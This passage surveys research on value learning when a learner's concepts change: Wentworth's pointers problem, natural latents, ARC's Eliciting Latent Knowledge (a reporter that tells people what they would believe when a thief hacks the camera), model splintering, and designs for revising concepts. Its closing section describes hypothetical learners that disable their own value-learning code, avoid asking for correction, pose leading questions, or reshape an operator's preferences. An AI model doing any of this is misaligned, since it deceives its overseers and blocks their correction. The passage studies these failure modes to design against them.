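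A learner can hold both models, which makes the dilemma less strict. It can use N to predict events and keep M as part of its description of the person, as Jessica Taylor's proposal requires. The person's concept of a ghost then appears in the learner's model as a fact about her mind. The learner still lacks a rule for how that concept should affect its plans, so the difficult part of Wentworth's problem remains.

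### Letting the person decide

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) separates several difficulties that people had discussed under this name. People can't evaluate options well enough for a learner to just optimise their judgements. Designers can't write out human values in full, so they must give the learner a compact instruction for finding them. Behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person values. The learner's ontology differs from the person's. And a learner that is unsure what people value may have an incentive to change their values into ones that are easier to satisfy. Demski thinks Wentworth is mainly concerned with the difference in ontology.

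Demski's own example is depression. People talk about it as a latent variable that explains why low mood, poor sleep and tiredness occur together. He says many psychologists think it is instead a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Either way, the latent variable is convenient because it makes the model simpler. For five symptoms that are each present or absent, a model that gives every combination its own probability needs 31 independent numbers, while a model with one hidden yes-or-no cause needs 11. But people who adopt the variable for convenience may come to care about it and want to cure depression.

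Suppose a learner models all the links between symptoms and has no variable for depression. It shouldn't adopt the goal of convincing people that their depression is gone, and if it falls back on the cruder human model that includes depression, it will treat people less effectively. Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the learner should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one.

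Demski proposes looking at the problem from the perspective of the person who wants help. Depression exists in her model, so she can ask whether the learner's estimates of it track the truth. His condition is that she believes the learner's estimate correlates robustly with the true value. Correlation with her own estimate would be the wrong target, because the learner could achieve it by fooling her. She may well trust the learner's estimate more than her own, as she might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression.

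This lets the learner use a model that she couldn't follow herself, but it depends on her judgement of who is reliable. Someone who believes in ghosts may trust a medium more than a physicist, so she may judge that the learner that behaves most like a medium tracks ghosts best. Demski answers that the learner should also learn her standards for good reasoning, including how she thinks people ought to revise their concepts. By those standards, it might be right to drop the variable and restate her values without it.

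Wentworth's ghost example confused some readers, because if there are no ghosts, nobody has to worry about their happiness. In Demski's stronger version, a woman and nearly everyone she knows try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and this is their reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. Then she learns that there are no ghosts. She might drop the explanation and keep the values, drop every value she had explained that way and keep only such things as physical pleasure and dancing, or try to work out which values she would have held anyway. She doesn't trust her first reaction to be right and needs help thinking the question through, so a learner that predicted that reaction perfectly would still not have learned what she values.

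One reader replied that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would go on protecting her family. Another pointed out that a person who lights incense for the ghosts may also be following custom or may like incense, and that a learner might give those motives some weight. The first reply is probably right about most mistaken concepts, but mixed motives make it harder to apply, since the learner can't tell from watching someone light incense how much of the motive depends on the ghosts.

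### Concepts that other models are sure to contain

Wentworth's constructive answer starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out to test in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). It holds that most of the high-level concepts people use reflect structure in the physical world. If so, a learner that studies the same world should arrive at many of the same concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell prove conditions under which one agent can be certain that its concept will translate into another agent's model.

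Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer in any sizeable region gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the positions and speeds of molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

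This simplified example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an introduction to the idea, shows how translation works. Someone draws a picture with one green line and one purple line, each vertical or horizontal at random. She copies the green line into a second picture and adds a new purple line, again at random. The direction of the green line is a natural latent because we can see it in either picture and, once we know it, the first purple line doesn't help us predict anything about the second picture.

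Now suppose a learner explains the same pictures with a variable of its own, which has four values:

| Learner's variable | Green line | Purple line in the first picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical | Vertical |
| 2 | Vertical | Horizontal |
| 3 | Horizontal | Vertical |
| 4 | Horizontal | Horizontal |

This variable also accounts for everything the pictures have in common, though it includes extra detail. If a person gives a vertical green line a utility of 1 and a horizontal one a utility of 0, the learner can translate her utilities as 1, 1, 0 and 0.

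If she cares about the first purple line instead, there is no such guarantee. A different learner might explain the pictures using only the direction of the green line, and knowing that direction would leave the purple line equally likely to point either way. In this example the learner could look at the first picture to find out, but it can't directly observe most of the latent variables people care about.

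Wentworth and Lorell prove that this pattern is general. They assume that the person and the learner assign the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, the person's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the learner's, whatever model the learner uses, if and only if the person's variable is a natural latent.

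In the exact case, the proof starts by fixing the value of the learner's variable, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, but redundancy requires them always to be equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the learner's variable determines the person's. For the converse, X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation, so a learner could use either one as its latent variable. A concept that translates into every model must therefore be recoverable from each part alone.

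The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's majority side is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

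The two agents can also be one learner before and after it changes its theory. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory explains everything those parts have in common, then any natural latent over them carries over to the new theory. This guarantee only requires the theories to agree about those two parts, whereas de Blanc's method has to compare whole models.

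### Values the guarantee may not cover

A person with a mistaken concept often makes mistaken predictions. Alice and the learner disagree about what will happen if she tries the courtyard door, so the theorem doesn't apply to those events. It could still apply to parts of the world where their predictions match, such as the taste and smell of coffee.

Even when the predictions match, the translation may lose what the person cared about. Suppose a family hears creaks in the attic and sees the candles flicker on the same nights, and takes both as signs that their grandmother's ghost is visiting. The learner attributes both to a draught. If either sign is enough to identify these nights, and the signs are otherwise unrelated, then "grandmother is visiting" is a natural latent, and it translates as "there is a draught". The theorem holds here, because the two variables always change together.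 But if the learner used this translation to give the family more visits, it would leave the windows open to create draughts, even though the family wants their grandmother's company.

Some systems have no natural latent. If a coin of unknown bias is flipped only three times, the flips are independent given the bias, but no single flip reveals the bias. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* shows that no other variable is a natural latent for them either. Something a person values may likewise leave too few traces. Whether a dying man privately forgave his brother, for example, may leave no trace outside his own head. A missing friend's survival probably leaves many traces, in her bank account and her neighbours' memories, whether or not anyone looks at them.

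Moral and social concepts are harder to assess. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that Wentworth and Lorell usually discuss gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely anything like friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes examples on which to try the mathematics, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but reports no test results. One reader suggested adding chairs, which vary greatly in shape and may share only that one person can sit on them. Another suggested honesty and asked whether someone who sets a poisoned ant trap is being dishonest to the ants. If honesty applies only between beings that communicate as rough equals, a much more capable AI system might have the concept but not apply it to us.

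There may also be too many natural latents. Robert Adragna points out in a forum comment that any group of dogs may share properties that dogs in general don't, such as three legs and grey fur. Ten dogs form 1,023 possible groups, and the theorem doesn't determine which of these patterns a learner will represent. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raises a related worry, that the account starts from things we already recognise, such as dogs, and works backwards.

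Wentworth and Lorell offer some general evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could mean. Researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and have successfully merged separately trained networks. But concepts can also diverge. In 2026, researchers comparing language models with human participants found models that classed some vegetables as fruit and some harmless objects as weapons.

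*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a follow-up to the test suite, suggests caution because natural latents depend on the environment, and language models have mostly observed text written by people, not the physical world. It also describes natural latents as finicky to find. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work in the area. The mathematics is sound, but nobody has yet shown that it covers much of what people value.

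### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the learner has a variable for what a person cares about, it still has to connect that variable to the person's word for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this problem well known with its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

ARC's example is a diamond in a vault with a camera. A program called the predictor forecasts what the camera will record under a given plan. A second program, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

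Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to show it in place, the translator says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it is still there. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on people's answers does not reward the truth over what the questioner thinks is true. Such training may even favour the simulator, because a person's beliefs could be easier to work out than the contents of an enormous predictor.

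The same ambiguity arises in RLHF when a rater thinks the cup is in the cupboard. A comment under Demski's post argues that the ambiguity affects any method that judges a system only by its outputs. Such a method can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to predict the feedback.

ARC then offered prizes for solutions. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and groups the proposals by the cases that would defeat them:

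- Trainers could reward a reporter whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's state, because the hacked camera gives the simulator nothing to respond to. But a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers and pick one of the worlds the person considers possible.
- Trainers could penalise abrupt changes of answer. If a thief raises a false screen faster each time, the simulator's answer flips once the screen goes up between two camera frames, while the translator's stays the same. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change internally and a large one in the world.
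- Trainers could penalise a reporter for reading too much of the predictor's state. But working out what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than working out what is true.

ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so one imaginable failure was enough to reject a proposal. These counterexamples show that none of the three ideas is guaranteed to work, but not that reporters trained in practice will be human simulators.

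Another proposal, *ELK contest submission*, would make the predictor use human concepts for its own predictions. A reporter that only simulated a person would then lose information and make those predictions worse. The proposal accepts one side of Wentworth's dilemma, since the predictor couldn't use anything that human concepts leave out.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells it how good the oversight is. The aim is for the deployed model to act as though an ideal evaluator were checking it. The paper cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about truth from a model's internal activity. These findings make it more likely that the model has knowledge to elicit. But no training example contains an ideal evaluator,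 so the model has to extrapolate. It might act as though the evaluator knew the truth, or as though the evaluator were a person with more cameras who could still be fooled.

### Does a factual question need values to answer it?

Some alignment researchers have argued that a guaranteed solution to ARC's problem would have a puzzling consequence. Suppose a method takes a yes-or-no question and a set of easy cases that people can answer correctly. It always returns a reporter that never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The argument then runs as follows:

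1. The reporter's new "yes" answers are all correct, so we can add those cases to the easy set.
2. We run the method again on the larger set, with a new predictor if necessary, and get another reporter.
3. We combine the reporters and answer "yes" whenever any of them does. The combination still never says "yes" wrongly.
4. If we can always find a suitable predictor, the process can settle only when it answers every case correctly.

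Some cases would eventually require people to decide how to extend their concepts. Suppose that robotic surgery turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth, and it starves. Nobody would mind if a diamond were mirrored in the same way. A reporter seems to need some idea of why people care about dogs and diamonds to know that "healthy" shouldn't carry over to the mirrored dog while "in the vault" can carry over to the mirrored diamond. But the training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where the information about values would come from.

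This argument doesn't prove that such a method is impossible, or that repeating it would ever reach the final stage. One critic replied that the argument begins with questions that have clear answers and later slips in cases where the question itself has become unclear. If the set includes those cases from the start, there was little reason to expect a predictor that suits all of it. Another critic suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous", so that a planner could look for plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. The planner could then keep the diamond whole without settling whether diamond dust counts as a diamond.

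The first reply defeats the argument as an objection to ARC's project, which covers only questions with unambiguous answers. The second works for diamonds but is incomplete for the mirrored dog. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy without hesitation, and a reporter trained on such answers might not identify the case as ambiguous. The owner could discover the problem by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, but would have to think to ask this before the surgery.

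## Designs for a value learner that keeps revising its concepts

Nobody can ask whether mirror-image molecules have made a dog unhealthy until somebody has the concept of such molecules. A learner that acts for someone over many years will keep encountering new concepts like this, and it needs a way to adopt them without losing what it has learned about the person's values. Researchers have outlined several designs, which differ in what the learner relies on when its concepts change: its original evidence, a warning that an old concept no longer fits, the person's own judgement, the reasons behind the person's values, or concepts learned from human writing.

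### Keep the evidence and infer again

A learner that can no longer evaluate its reward function may still have the evidence from which it inferred that function. Soares suggests using this evidence to repair the diamond system, whose tool could find no basic carbon atoms. The system already has methods for inferring a world model from sense data, and it could use them to infer what its labelled examples were about. Each time it found a better model, it would reinterpret the examples in the new terms and attach the value labels again. If it had examined samples of diamond, it would use nuclear physics to work out what was on the bench when the programmers entered a high label.

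De Blanc's method translates the states of the old model, so it can carry over that model's mistakes. In Soares's proposal, the learner reinterprets the original data, which it can do only if it kept them. If Ben's robot stored only "contains milk" or "no milk" for each drink he refused or accepted, it has nothing to reinterpret. If it kept the camera footage, it can look again for stomach aches and remarks about cows once it has concepts for them. But if every carton held ordinary milk and Ben never gave a reason, the footage fits all the explanations equally well.

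Soares calls the approach promising but far from ready to formalise. He thinks it needs a better theory of multi-level world models, because people rarely think about their surroundings in terms of atoms, and their labels may not correspond to any one level of the learner's model. A label that rates a picture of an engagement ring highly could refer to the carbon lattice, the gem or the engagement.

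A value learner can also use behaviour instead of labels as evidence when it revises its concepts. Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could apply IRL to itself. He imagined a diamond-maximising agent that believes in something like ancient Greek science. When it learns quantum physics, it no longer knows what a diamond is, so it replays its past behaviour and looks for a utility function, defined in terms of quantum physics, that would explain what it did.

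The agent has to explain that behaviour by what it believed at the time. Some ancient writers thought that rock crystal was ice frozen so hard that it couldn't melt. Suppose the agent spent ten days packing water in snow, expecting two crystals a day and no ice, when it could have searched a river bed for one crystal a day. It now knows that the snow produces two lumps of ice and no crystals. With β = 2 and a value of 1 for each thing it wants, the probability that it packs snow on a given day is:

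| | Planning with its new beliefs | Planning with its old beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| It wants crystals | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| It wants ice | 0.98 | 0.50 |

If the agent uses its new beliefs, the ten days favour the hypothesis that it wanted ice by more than a billion to one, but if it uses its old beliefs, they favour crystals by nearly 290 to one.

Unlike anyone watching Alice, this agent can store its old model, so it doesn't have to guess what it used to believe. But that model makes its predictions, such as "two crystals", in a vocabulary of earth, air, fire and water. To test the hypothesis that it wanted bonded carbon, the agent must first work out what those crystals are in terms of carbon. A reader of Armstrong's proposal objected that the proposal moves the difficulty of mapping between ontologies into the behavioural model, which must then explain the agent's strangely correlated errors.

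The objection is right, but comparing the two models leaves out the recorded occasions when the agent found a crystal, looked at it and kept it. The agent's new model can describe those objects too, though they may not settle what should count as a diamond, since some of them were probably quartz. Armstrong expected the method to preserve the agent's behaviour in familiar circumstances, and noted that an agent that knows quantum physics has far more options. If the agent can now make diamond dust by the tonne, its history of collecting gems doesn't show whether it wanted dust.

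Armstrong's research agenda for learning human values stores the old model along with each piece of evidence. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the agenda as starting from "partial preferences". Each is a simple judgement that one thing is better than another, stored with the model the person was supposedly using when they made it. The procedure sorts these judgements by level, with preferences about preferences above preferences about things. It combines them from the top down, updating itself after each level, until it has a utility function over world histories. For the man with the cold, it would record a preference for taking antibiotics, along with his model in which they kill every germ. A learner whose own model includes viruses can then detect that the preference depends on a mistake.

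All these proposals let the learner replace its states, features and transition function. It still can't change the form in which it recorded the evidence, and it needs a rule for how beliefs and values lead people to act or to label things. If that rule is wrong, the learner will repeat the error every time it returns to the recorded evidence.

### Notice when a concept comes apart

Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happened to "contains milk" when lactose-free milk arrived. A coarse concept splits into finer ones, so one situation in the old model corresponds to several in the new one. *Technical model refinement formalism*, an early attempt to make this precise, defines a model by a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q. The formalism is meant to describe any move from one imperfect model to another. In Ben's kitchen, the new carton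 adds features to F and changes Q's predictions about which drinks he will refuse.

The next task is to extend the old concept to the new situations, which Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. One of his examples is a way to limit an AI's power by measuring how well it could achieve various goals and penalising changes in that measure. The measure tracks power and side effects in typical situations but not in general, so an AI might gain power without changing it. Similarly, low readings on a carbon dioxide meter coincide with clean air until an AI rewarded for low readings finds that it can tamper with the meter.

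The learner has to detect the split before it can use this design. It can check whether its features still explain what the person does, as Bobu and colleagues' robot arm did. It can also check whether its inputs still resemble its training data, but this second check misses splits caused by the learner's own updates. For example, further training might change how a network represents cups even though the kitchen stays the same.

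The learner also has to work out which differences matter. Soares imagines training a system on happy people, with high labels, and suffering people, with low ones. The training data include no machines that imitate happiness, so the system may count such machines as happy people. Ideally it would notice this gap and ask about it, but the data leave countless other questions open too. Soares describes a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and the programmers lose interest long before it asks whether brains are necessary. He suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, since people find it obvious that brains matter more than wind.

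Until it gets an answer, a learner has to act on several candidate values. Suppose Ben refused milk, and his robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the lactose being the reason, 0.25 to the taste and 0.15 to the dairy industry. It can serve black coffee, worth 0 under every explanation, or a latte with lactose-free milk, worth 1 if lactose was the reason and −1 otherwise. The latte has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.2, so the robot serves it. But behaviour doesn't determine the scale of a reward function. If the rewards under the dairy-industry explanation were ten times as large, the latte's expected value would be 0.6 − 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.15, and the robot would serve black coffee.

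Jessica Taylor calls this the problem of "loudness" and considers two rules that avoid it. One rule puts the choice to a vote among the candidate values, weighted by their probabilities, and the latte wins with 60 per cent. This works badly if most of the probability is on the wrong values. The other rule allows only plans that are at least as good as shutting down under every candidate, which excludes the latte. Taylor thinks some version of this could work, but it can also stop a learner from acting. If the robot's list included the remote possibility that Ben hates being served by machines, it couldn't even bring him black coffee. A reader of her post suggested a compromise in which the learner treats the candidates as parties to a negotiation.

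Asking Ben is better here than any of these rules. If the annoyance of being asked subtracts 0.1, the robot can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, because it will serve the latte only if he wants it. The robot can add candidates to the list as its concepts split, but it can be cautious only about candidates already on it. For example, if Ben gave up milk because his doctor told him to cut down on calcium, neither voting nor the cautious rule would account for that.

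### Leave the evaluation to the person

A learner doesn't need to translate between its model and the person's if it never uses its own concepts to judge a plan. One of the planners that Taylor considered works this way. The learner contributes its ability to search, and it looks for the plan that scores highest under the person's model. In Taylor's example, someone has a logic problem that they can't solve, and the planner finds a solution that would work according to that person's model. An approval-directed agent is similar, but it chooses the action that the person would rate highest instead of a whole plan. Either system can revise its own concepts without changing how it judges plans or actions.

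But the planner then ignores whatever the person doesn't understand. Taylor imagines an AI that solves a problem using nanotechnology, while the person's model predicts the nanotechnology won't do anything. The person would expect the plan to achieve very little and would overlook any damage it might cause.

In the discussion under Taylor's post, a critic argued for avoiding goal inference altogether. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" of working out what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and unlimited data about their behaviour. The critic suspected that even this problem has no well-defined answer. The alternatives the critic knew of define everything in terms of human behaviour, so they also avoid ontology identification.

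The critic also argued that imitating people, or planning with their ontology, works well only if people can develop world models as good as the AI's. If people can do this, perhaps with help, the critic thought value learning would probably be solved at the level of detail Taylor was discussing. People could then probably make plans as good as the AI's, so the AI might as well imitate them. The critic thought approval-directed agents were worth considering only because imitating how someone does a task may be harder than doing it some other way. The critic was still much more optimistic about this approach than about translating values into the AI's ontology.

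Taylor came to agree in part. She had worked on ontology identification because she saw few promising ways to work on goal inference directly, and because it could help with concrete physical tasks. After writing the post, she became more interested in approaches that avoid the problem. The most promising one she could think of was a planner that uses the person's ontology and takes the AI's different predictions into account, but doesn't use the AI's internal representation. She thought something like this might work without solving ontology identification directly.

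How easily an AI can state its predictions in a person's own concepts depends on what it has to predict. The AI can tell the man with the cold that if he takes his antibiotics, a thermometer will still read 39 degrees tomorrow, and he needs no new concepts to understand this. But to tell Soares's operator whether her friend is really safe, the AI has to connect a latent variable in its own model to her idea of safety. This is ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the AI faces it even if it leaves every value judgement to her.

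Taylor thought it plausible that within a few years, a few researchers could develop useful world models with several levels for tasks like making diamond. The critic doubted that this would lead to a general solution, because much of what people know isn't a summary of physical facts at any level of detail. Taylor agreed that such summaries wouldn't be enough.

A powerful search can also exploit reliance on a person's judgement, a problem Soares discusses for moral arguments. In everyday life, an argument that convinces smart, sceptical people is often valid, but a superintelligent system that searches for the most convincing argument may find one that is invalid and almost irresistible. Asking a person to label the argument valid or invalid may not help, because it may already have persuaded them. A search for the plan that someone will rate most highly has the same weakness.

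This design defines its standard of evaluation using the person's current concepts. The standard improves when the person learns something, so the person does the revising that other designs leave to the value learner. That seems reasonable for planning a kitchen or a holiday, but it's much less reassuring for a new drug, where the person may have no concept for an important side effect.

### Derive new values from the reasons behind old ones

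People often apply their values to things they have never encountered. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives a legal example. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, landowners could in principle have sued airlines for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, because otherwise every transcontinental flight could have led to countless lawsuits.

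A learner that knew only that people wanted landownership to extend upwards forever would have sided with landowners against aircraft flying over their land. To arrive at the new rule, which let aircraft fly over private land, it would have needed to know why people cared about owning land. Sotala suggests that this rule allowed a valuable kind of travel without substantially weakening landowners' position. The same reasons also limit the rule. In United States v. Causby (1946), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property from a chicken farmer by flying military aircraft so low over his land that he could no longer use it for his business.

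Sotala objects to treating preferences as black boxes that only output choices. In one experiment, children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats and got two, so a learner that looked only at their choices would conclude they preferred fewer treats. Neuroscientists also distinguish wanting something from liking it, and Sotala thinks a value learner should give more weight to liking, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

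Sotala proposes that human values are concepts with emotional weight. In his account, people form concepts that group situations by their connection to past rewards. The feelings attached to those concepts encode at least part of a situation's value, which includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. He points to a DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it formed similar representations of screens with similar value, even when the screens looked very different.

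Emotions could extend such concepts to new situations. People feel sad when they lose something they value, whatever it is. Sotala cites the prediction that if people could clone themselves, a man who wanted this ability would feel sad if he believed he had lost it. No list of physical features drawn from earlier losses would have included cloning.

Feelings can also spread in harmful ways. Someone with a fear of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation in which someone might invite them to a zoo. Sotala uses this example to show that emotion behaves like a value function, which passes value back from one situation to those that lead to it. A learner shouldn't automatically endorse each new feeling, because a person with the phobia may well regard the fear of invitations as a problem to treat.

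De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats this kind of extension as a calculation. He points out that he can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, without ever having seen the man near a scorpion. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion would threaten it. For an outcome o, which may affect other outcomes x₁ to xₙ, de Font-Reaulx writes:

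V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value that the outcome has for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to expected value through x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

P is the person's own estimate of the probabilities, and ¬ means "not". In his example, Miriam values a flu vaccination only because it helps her avoid flu. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she thinks vaccination lowers her risk of flu from 0.3 to 0.1. The vaccination is then worth (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.3) = 2 to her. By the same formula, a new nasal spray that she believes would lower the risk to 0.05 is worth 2.5, although she has never made a choice about nasal sprays. If she learns that she is already immune, both values fall to zero.

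A learner could also use the formula to correct a mistaken value. Suppose the man with the cold values a quick recovery at 10 and thinks antibiotics raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The pills are then worth 6 to him. The learner knows that the pills don't affect his recovery and will give him a stomach ache, which he values at −1. If it keeps his values for these outcomes but uses its own probabilities, the pills are worth −1.

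De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a learner should make that substitution. He asks what it should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on their health. The formula can calculate both what the smoker wants now and what they would want with better information, but it doesn't determine which of the two the learner should use.

The approach requires the learner to find the right reasons for a person's behaviour. If Miriam had the vaccination because her employer required it, the learner can infer little from it about how she feels about flu. De Font-Reaulx cites extensive evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected value, but this doesn't show that an observer could recover those computations from behaviour. He knows of no Bayesian IRL method that represents values as such a hierarchy.

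Reasons eventually run out, so the learner still needs a fixed set of things that matter for their own sake, represented by r, and it needs to recognise those things in each new model. If a family values their grandmother's company for its own sake, the formula contains no further reason to guide a learner that has attributed her visits to a draught.

### Start from the concepts in pretrained models

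A language model learns something about ownership, health and friendship from human writing before anyone tries to teach it a particular person's values. A designer could look for these concepts inside the network and state the goal in terms of them, so the learner wouldn't have to construct them from behaviour. How well this would work depends on how closely the model's concepts match human ones.

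According to the 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, most human concepts would have faithful, robust and reasonably short translations into a strong AI's internal ontology if the natural abstraction hypothesis were broadly true. The essay gives a personal estimate of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent for the probability that the more pessimistic view of AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is correct.

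Pessimists can accept that some of an AI's concepts will match human ones. An AI that predicts the natural world, for example, may well have a recognisable concept of an electron. But pessimists expect larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on the AI's own workings. An AI that doesn't experience effort might have no concept that corresponds to "easy to understand". These differences matter for value learning because concepts such as comfort and autonomy seem to depend more on human psychology than the concept of an electron does.

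Existing results give each side some support. GPT-4o found the missing feature in the cup-and-laptop task, but in the 2026 comparison of models with people, some models classed harmless objects as weapons. A household robot with that error might take away its owner's walking stick. These results concern models that had finished training and fairly ordinary objects, so they are weak evidence about whether further training would preserve a concept such as autonomy.

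Further training could change even an accurate concept. If a goal refers to a pattern inside a network, the next update may alter that pattern or give it another role. A designer could freeze a copy of the original network to evaluate outcomes, while a newer network makes the predictions. This would preserve the old concepts, but the frozen copy would have a fixed ontology, and someone would have to translate the newer network's predictions into it.

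Having the right concept isn't enough to make a system act on it. As Soares points out, people can understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong. A model might likewise have an accurate concept of what its designers meant and still pursue something else.

### Why a learner might protect its present values

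A learner that can revise its values may have a reason to prevent the revision. Soares imagines a system that mistakenly gives high ratings to outcomes full of machines that imitate happy people. The system predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer of the machines, which would be a loss by its present ratings. If it can remove the part of itself that learns values, that may be its highest-rated action. Programmers could try to protect that part of the code, but Soares doubts the protection would be reliable once the system can model and modify itself.

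Taylor finds a similar problem in systems that follow a person's changing goals. Suppose an assistant is helping someone fill in a job application, but tomorrow the person may decide to go back to university. If the assistant judges future outcomes by today's goal, it has a reason to make sure its future self keeps working on the application.

One answer, which cooperative IRL adopts, is to give the learner a goal that stays the same when its estimate of what a person wants changes. For example, suppose the robot's best guess is that Ben wants lactose-free lattes, and that asking him has no downside.

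- If it treats its best guess as the goal, serving a latte without asking is worth 1. Asking is worth only 0.6, because there is a 0.4 chance that the answer will make it serve black coffee, which its present goal scores at 0. So it avoids asking.
- If its goal is whatever Ben really wants, serving a latte without asking is worth 0.2, as before. Asking is worth 0.6, because it avoids serving a latte he doesn't want. So it asks.

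*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes two objections to assistance games, which include cooperative IRL, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares wrote his paper. MIRI thinks that nobody knows how to build such a system for human values at all, and that even someone who did wouldn't know how to build it correctly. IRL has worked for helicopter flight, where researchers supplied a model with a few free parameters and set them using a skilled pilot's flying, but there is no such model for human values.

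The problem of fully updated deference arises when the learner expects to learn little more. Suppose the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that lactose was the reason. Serving the latte without asking is now worth 0.98, while asking is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, where 0.1 is the penalty for asking, so the robot stops asking. That is sensible if its list of explanations contains the true one. But if Ben is really following his doctor's advice about calcium, the robot will be confident and wrong, and it will expect no benefit from letting him correct it.

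For the same reason, uncertainty about a fixed target gives a learner reason to accept new evidence, but not necessarily new concepts. The robot values Ben's answer because it can learn from that answer under its present rules. If an update would change which of his words and actions count as evidence of what he wants, the robot may judge the update to be a mistake under those same rules.

A learner can also interfere with the evidence. *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the 2020 paper *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, explains that an AI can manipulate many learning processes that seem sensible, including updating a prior on evidence. Designers have to specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences, and the AI may be able to exploit what they specify.

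Suppose Ben's robot takes his answers at face value and can score higher if it concludes that he wants a latte. If it asks neutrally, he says he wants one 60 per cent of the time. If it asks, "You'd like a nice latte, wouldn't you?", politeness raises that to 90 per cent. The robot can therefore raise its expected score by asking the leading question. A natural safeguard is to require that the robot's choice of wording can't change what it concludes on average. To meet this requirement, the robot needs a model of how the wording affects Ben's answer.

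Changing Ben's real preferences would be even more effective. Soares warns that a system may manipulate its operator into having preferences that are easier to satisfy. Designers can't forbid it to influence the operator, because every question it asks has some effect. He argues that the initial system should instead give low ratings to actions that would remove its ability to learn values. This is part of what he calls corrigibility, which also requires that the system not resist correction or manipulate the people who correct it. No complete proposal for such a system existed when he wrote in 2015.

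Taylor looks for a solution in what people already want. People generally prefer to stay in control of their lives, and they may study moral philosophy even though it could change their moral opinions. The job applicant, for example, wants help with the form but also wants to be able to abandon it. If the learner counts this preference for autonomy among people's goals, it has a reason to let their other goals change.

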